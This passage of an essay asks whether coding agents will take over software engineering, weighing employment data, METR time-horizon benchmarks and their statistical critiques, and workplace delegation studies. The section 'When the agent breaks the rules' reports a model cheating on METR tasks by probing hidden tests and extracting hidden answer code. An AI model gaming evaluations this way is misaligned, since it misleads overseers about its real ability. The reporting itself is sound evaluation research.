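The two occupations overlap, so some of this shift may be only a change of job titles, which have long reflected status as well as duties in this field. The historian Ensmenger's *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* describes how, during the 1950s and 1960s, programmers and those around them kept renegotiating what a programmer was. By 1968, according to a review of his book *The Computer Boys Take Over*, programmers were calling their work "software engineering".

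The combined figure for programmers and developers is more reliable because it doesn't change when programmers are retitled as developers. Even if all 398,000 of the missing programmers had become developers, they would account for less than half of the developers' growth. Together, the two occupations grew three times as fast as US employment overall, but only by 1.6% a year, compared with 4.1% for developers alone. Citing only the developers' figure therefore makes the profession look much healthier than it was.

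The combined figure also has limitations. The Bureau revised its classification in 2010 and 2018, and in 2019 and 2020 it counted software testers together with developers before separating them again. Employers may have retitled some systems analysts as developers, which would exaggerate the growth. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, and the Bureau cautions against using it to compare distant years. Most importantly, the totals don't track individuals, so the profession's 43% growth doesn't show whether a programmer who lost a job in 2003 ever found another.

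### What the failed forecasts are worth

Those who expect the profession to survive coding agents can cite a long series of failed forecasts that new tools would replace programmers. From compilers to low-code tools, people repeatedly mistook the task a tool automated for the whole job. Amdahl's formula and growing demand for software explain why the profession survived each time, so its survival was not just luck.

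Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate, from the historical record alone, the chance that the next wave of automation ends the programming profession. If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. If compilers, COBOL, fourth-generation languages, expert systems, CASE tools, offshoring and low-code count as seven trials, none of which ended the profession, the chance that the next wave does is one in nine, or about 11%.

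However, the seven forecasts made different claims. Hopper thought that compilers might replace coders, and they largely did. Blinder considered programming the easiest job to move abroad, and most US programming jobs have since disappeared, though offshoring was only one possible cause. Neither Hopper nor IBM predicted the end of the whole profession. The forecasts were therefore fairly accurate about narrow jobs that consist of carrying out someone else's detailed decisions, but inaccurate about the profession as a whole. This should worry junior engineers whose work still fits that description.

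The earlier tools also fell far short of P1, the premise that machines will do nearly all the tasks. Compilers and fourth-generation languages both need a person to state exactly what the program should do. Brooks cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who called automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. The history is good evidence about what happens when machines take over part of the work and demand keeps growing, but it includes no case in which machines could do nearly all the work.

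Coding agents can act on requests that are far too vague for a FORTRAN compiler. If a clinic manager asks for a way to charge patients who cancel late, an agent can choose a deadline, write the code and tests, run them and correct its own mistakes. Someone still has to decide whether 24 hours is a fair deadline, but the agent can ask the manager directly, without an engineer in between.

An occupation's long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every occupation that machines eliminate has survived all earlier predictions of its end. If someone had predicted the end of elevator operators every year from 1900, Laplace's rule would have put the chance at 2% in 1950, shortly before automatic elevators displaced them. The rule does not account for the obstacle to automation, which in that case was passengers' discomfort, or for whether that obstacle is weakening. In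 programming, the main obstacle was that tools needed exact instructions. How well agents handle loosely specified work is better evidence of whether that obstacle is weakening than the history of COBOL is.

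## What time-horizon benchmarks measure

Coding agents can act on much vaguer requests than a compiler can, but this alone doesn't show how much of an engineer's work they can do. The best-known attempt to measure that comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert two hours.

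METR's chart shows these horizons growing exponentially, and people often cite it as evidence for P1, the premise that AI will do nearly all the tasks that engineers now do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who post the chart also often imply, and sometimes state, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It starts with a suite of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

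METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions as the agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

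Next, the agent attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Each agent has its own h and β, and METR chooses the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. Similar tasks count for less than they would separately, so that a large group of near-duplicates doesn't dominate the result. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the task length at any success rate p:

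t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an old model by now but a convenient illustration. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. From these two figures,

β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815.

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 3.5 times GPT-5's horizon. Raising 3.5 to the power 0.815 gives 2.8, so GPT-5's chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.8), or about 26%.

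| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 26% is probably slightly too high. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made all its curves a little too shallow, and a steeper curve gives long tasks a lower chance of success.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, if they finish it at all. The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which tasks an agent always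 gets right can delegate them with far more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify, but running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

### From seconds to days

The original paper covered models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, could do tasks that take a person about a second, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take about four minutes. Over the whole period, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, in 2030. In a note published in January (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote that this growth rate and the 2030 extrapolation were the paper's most important numbers, and that any one model's exact horizon mattered much less.

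Progress then seems to have sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Agents were also becoming too capable for the test to measure well. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks, but none above 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

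This surprised even people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

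When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, and the suite no longer had enough of these for the best agents.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the measurements with much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They estimated that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The 95% interval corresponds to annual growth of about fivefold to fiftyfold.

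The update also included more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its score, works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan expects engineers to keep deciding what to build, was not surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests.

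### The case for extending the trend

If the November trend continues, the 50% horizon will reach 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work, in July 2027. Reaching a working year of about 1,900 hours would take another 3.25 doublings, or just under a year at 3.6 months each, so agents would have an even chance of completing a year-long software task by about July 2028.

The trend has a long record for this kind of forecast. Horizons have grown from about a second to many hours, a factor of more than 10,000, while developers changed how they built and trained their models several times. Cotra forecast slightly faster growth than the long-run trend, and within two months thought that forecast was too low. METR considered a curve that levels off but rejected it, having seen no sign of a slowdown.

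Long tasks also require abilities that short ones don't. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. To complete a task like this that would take a person a month, an agent must plan, notice its own mistakes and change course. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so agents cannot extend their horizons just by working through a long list of short problems.

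People who extrapolate the trend also have a good answer to the objection that a 50% success rate is too low for real work. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about ten times as long for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 80% horizon would have to double between 2.5 and 3.4 times to match the current 50% horizon. If the trend continues and the ratio stays in this range, agents will reach any given task length at 80% reliability only 9 to 12 months after they reach it at 50%.

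The same reasoning applies to skills at which agents are worse. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models had trouble recognising what was on the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for such work grow as fast as those for software, they will reach today's software horizons in about two years. METR has found exponential growth in other domains too, so this assumption is reasonable, though not certain.

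The dates depend heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from the trend's level in November 2026, which is about 43 hours if the trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027.

| Doubling time | 200 hours | 1,900 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (lower end of the interval) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months (central estimate) | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4.9 months (upper end of the interval) | October 2027 | February 2029 |
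| 7 months (estimate of March 2025) | March 2028 | January 2030 |

Even if progress slowed by half, back to the original rate, agents would reach a horizon of one working year at the beginning of 2030. Someone who rejects P1 for the next ten years therefore has to argue that the trend will break, not just slow modestly, or that the horizon measures something other than the ability to do an engineer's tasks.

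### Why eight hours is not a day's work

METR itself makes the second argument, giving three reasons why AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs, even though most people work about eight hours a day.

The first is context. METR's contractors have never seen the task, so their times are close to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Suppose the engineer at the booking software company can fix the double-booking bug in an hour because they wrote the calendar code. A contractor who first has to read the code might need eight hours. METR would count this as an eight-hour task, but an agent that completes it saves the company one hour of the engineer's time.

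METR's second reason is that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while horizons in other domains can be many times shorter. This matters less for software engineers than for most workers, but engineers also do other kinds of work, such as checking by eye whether a web page displays properly. Even within programming, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict whether an agent can do it. OpenAI compared success rates with prices on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming work. The price of a task should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but it did not correlate with a model's chance of success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

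METR's last reason is that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Engineers deal with other people, and no program can score whether a clinic manager is happy with a new cancellation rule. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The same drop appears when maintainers review agents' code.

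The clean tasks may also favour AI because developers can train their models on anything that a computer can grade. Kwa explains that to avoid overestimating performance at work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which is hard. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. That leaves out tasks that models are much further from being able to do, which could make progress across the whole job look faster than it is.

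These limits make very long horizons difficult to interpret. Most projects that last for months involve several people, but all the tasks in the suite Kwa described are self-contained, and none requires talking to a person. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole project without any feedback. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that could distinguish the two.

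Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each will take an engineer longer to fix. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's formula would put GPT-5's 98% horizon at just over a minute, though this is only a rough indication because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

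### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

A horizon estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Alexander Barry, who analysed the method for METR in March 2026, considers this the largest source of uncertainty. Of the 228 tasks, 34 were public, and a model might have seen them in training. When Barry removed them, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, small differences between models' horizons mean little, because a few tasks can change the result by 40%.

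The shape of the curve also affects the estimate, so better results can produce a shorter horizon. When Barry counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With METR's formula, occasional failures on very easy tasks produce a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon rises from about 70 minutes to more than two hours.

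The human times are uncertain too. METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks and used experts' estimates for those. Barry found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the task's true length, and that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. Times for the tasks that appear longest are more likely than others to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this with one rough method would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

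Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. METR ignores them when it calculates a task's length, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If three people finish in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as two people's times usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

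The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's tests. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the line on the chart but doesn't change its slope. Errors in the level therefore matter fairly little for forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so even an error that large would shift the date when agents reach a 1,900-hour horizon by only about four months.

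An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than METR's figures indicate, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Kwa mentions a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so their lengths are estimated. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

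### Whether the trend holds for longer tasks

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They instead let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Their approach predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's did on all 12 of their measures.

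Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task is hardly harder for AI than one that takes a person a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match METR's, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

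Their result is more of a problem for extrapolation, because they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same straight line. If difficulty is flat between 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement in agents could suddenly increase the horizon tenfold. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall even while the models improve as fast as before. METR's November tasks are longer than the ones Nguyen and Fithian analysed, but a forecast for 1,900 hours still goes far beyond them.

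The shape of the growth is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth to METR's data, including steady exponential growth, growth that accelerates and growth that levels off. All four matched the past equally well but gave different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With accelerating growth, it could do so as early as July 2028. Kwa reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single assumption about acceleration can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

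Moss also argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, because its method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If that is right, any 80% milestone would come 3.3 doublings later, or about a year. Most of Barry's corrections, however, would raise the 80% horizon. The disagreement is unresolved, so the 80% figures are less certain than the 50% ones.

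### When the agent breaks the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Sometimes the model submitted unfinished work to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that included information about the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports the results of scoring them this way and in two other ways.

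| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At 3.6 months per doubling, this difference equals more than 16 months of progress, so the choice of scoring rule matters more than any of the statistical choices Barry examined.

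Counting attempts where the model cheated as successes is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, because a programmer who finds out what the tests check and writes code that passes only those has not built the feature. But counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without the shortcut. Removing them is fair only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, and it may well cheat more when it is stuck.

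METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The wording of the task and the software around the model can affect how often it cheats, so part of the difference may come from how METR ran the test. The problem will probably recur with any automatic scoring, because a more capable agent is better at doing the task and at finding ways around it.

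### Task length and the engineer's week

P1 is about the tasks in an engineer's job, most of which are short. The longest task in the week of the dental clinics' engineer was writing the cancellation feature, which took a day and a half, or about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of that length in February 2026. To succeed 80% of the time on such a task, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 66 to 123 hours, given the ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the November trend, agents would reach that horizon in the first half of 2027.

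For programming tasks with a clear goal and a reliable test, METR's evidence therefore supports P1 well. Each horizon is uncertain, but measurement error is much too small to explain the growth, and the remaining doubts about the level would delay the date by months rather than decades. These tasks include writing the feature once somebody has settled the rule, and most of the work on the double-booking bug. The dates are probably too early for the real job. The engineer already knows the code, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google.

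Monday's meeting is difficult because the two managers may disagree, leave out an exception or change their minds when they see the result. It takes only an hour or two, well within the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. If length were the main obstacle, agents would already be close to doing the whole week's work. METR's original suite has no task like the meeting, so its success rates are almost no help in predicting how agents would handle it.

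Someone who expects P1 to come true soon could reply that these abilities will develop along with the horizon, because anyone who spends a year building a large system has to make many decisions that the instructions don't cover. This is a good reason to expect an agent with a horizon of 1,900 hours to be far better at design than today's agents, even if all the tasks in the test are self-contained. It is a weaker reason to expect the agent to be good at finding out what a clinic manager wants, because an agent can complete a self-contained task without asking anyone.

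The open-ended tasks in METR's November update are more relevant to this question. They show that models' judgment lagged behind their coding as of late 2026, which is evidence against the claim that P1 is already true. They don't show how long the gap will last, because a first set of results on judgment can't establish a trend. METR could calculate a doubling time for software tasks because it had results for models going back to 2019.

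## How benchmark success compares with success at work

METR's time horizons come from tasks that METR chose partly because a program could score them. An employer needs to know how often an agent finishes work the company wants done, to a standard the company accepts. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to measure this. Agents generally did worse on these measures than on benchmarks, but their results improved quickly where researchers repeated the measurements.

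### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents real tasks throughout the day. In its report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed such tasks without human help. The table groups tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
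| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. All these rates are averages across whichever agents the researchers were using at the time, so they don't measure the performance of any single model.

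In a September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had described how it measured success. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out can change the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 32 and clearly fail at 38, and the other 30 are uncertain. The reported rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated the method for its comparison of March with October.

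Success without help is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets a working result has still saved time, but the task doesn't count towards the 35%.

OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the rise in success rates. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and increase the share of easy tasks to 72%, the overall rate rises to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

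The bias could also go the other way, because people give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who requested at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect. But if the tasks in each group also became harder, the agents improved more than the table suggests. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

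Converting the success rates into time horizons with METR's formula and the slope estimated for GPT-5 gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes in March and 2.5 hours in October, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. That growth rate is almost exactly METR's latest estimate, but the horizon on METR's own tasks was about 40 hours by the autumn. Taken at face value, these figures imply that performance on delegated work is improving as fast as benchmark performance but is about 14 months behind it. The calculation is rough because the slope and the mix of tasks may have changed.

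OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, agents raise the value of each person's work by a factor of 1.67. The question was hypothetical, though, and in interviews researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI also sells these agents and its staff are well practised in using them, so other companies may benefit less.

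Anthropic publishes a more lenient measure, the share of work that Claude leads. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Claude itself provided some of the underlying ratings.

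### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and automated tests check its solution. In the real projects, a maintainer also has to approve each change before it becomes part of the program.

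For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs). These addressed 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

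The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

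Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

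The comparison was harder on the agents than real work would be because they had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes and does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The review was easier than real work in other respects, since maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests and the human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines.

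Agents seem to have more trouble with larger changes. In an earlier test, reported in METR's *Research update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff found none of the solutions they reviewed ready to merge. The sample is small, so the 38% has a margin of error of 19 points either way, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. Still, failing every review is much worse than failing half of them.

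Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 problems for this and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. In its sample, passing bad code was a much bigger problem than rejecting good code.

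METR's data can't show whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only the best model of each period. The study included no models from 2026, so it is weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept current agents' work.

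### How much time developers save

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools, which were mostly based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

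The slowdown surprised many experts because the best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The maintainer study helps explain the slowdown, since developers have to find and fix mistakes that automatic tests miss. The developers in the trial also knew the code better than any agent did. The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores and developers' impressions can both mislead, but its estimate of AI's effect on productivity is now out of date.

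METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that AI now speeds developers up materially, but the method has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, METR sees six tasks that take 5.5 hours with AI instead of six hours without it, a saving of 8%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its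 raw data showed.

Timing each task separately can also hide the time saved when developers run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a developer hands all three to agents that finish after 90 minutes. Each task takes 50% longer than it would by hand, but the developer finishes all three in half the time. METR has been exploring other methods, such as estimating time savings from records of coding sessions.

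In SWE-chat, a public dataset of real coding sessions released in April 2026, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' commits. Discarded code doesn't always mean the agent failed. A developer who asks for three versions of a booking page and keeps the best one throws away two-thirds of the code but may be delighted with the result. Surviving code can also be bad, since users sometimes commit it without reading it. The sessions predate the models of the second half of 2026, and people who make their sessions public may not be typical.

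### Whole projects and an employer's standard

Freelance projects are a tougher test than single changes to existing code, because the agent has to deliver everything the client ordered. In *Remote Labor Index*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made from 240 such projects. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare each result with the paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

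| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The results for the last three models are from July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. This difference is well within the margin of error, which is almost 5 points either way with 240 projects. The sixfold rise in eight months is too large to be chance. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current agents may well do better.

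The Remote Labor Index is weak evidence about software engineers. Its projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio, so the overall success rate could be much higher or lower than the rate for software. The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, since a freelancer who builds a web page from a written brief doesn't have to keep a clinic's booking system running for five years. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this and two similar benchmarks and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

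Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own employees' work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems several of his tasks, and they failed all of them. One was to rebuild an interactive web interface for an economic model. Another was to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites, where the agent got the footnotes wrong. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI would be able to do the copying task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

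In October 2026 Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

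An agent that scores 65% on a benchmark may be able to take over much less than 65% of the work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% it meets them all about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Agents could therefore improve for a long time while finishing few tasks to an employer's standard, and then become able to take over many within a short period. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that agents meet the easier ones first, so the remaining 35% may take longer than we would expect from this arithmetic.

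Epoch removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Epoch ran the test on six models, including the two that lead its index of general AI capabilities, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

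Epoch's staff chose the tasks and judged the results, and 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample. Most of an engineer's week also differs from Epoch's work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement, so they might have scored higher at a software company.

### Where the gap comes from

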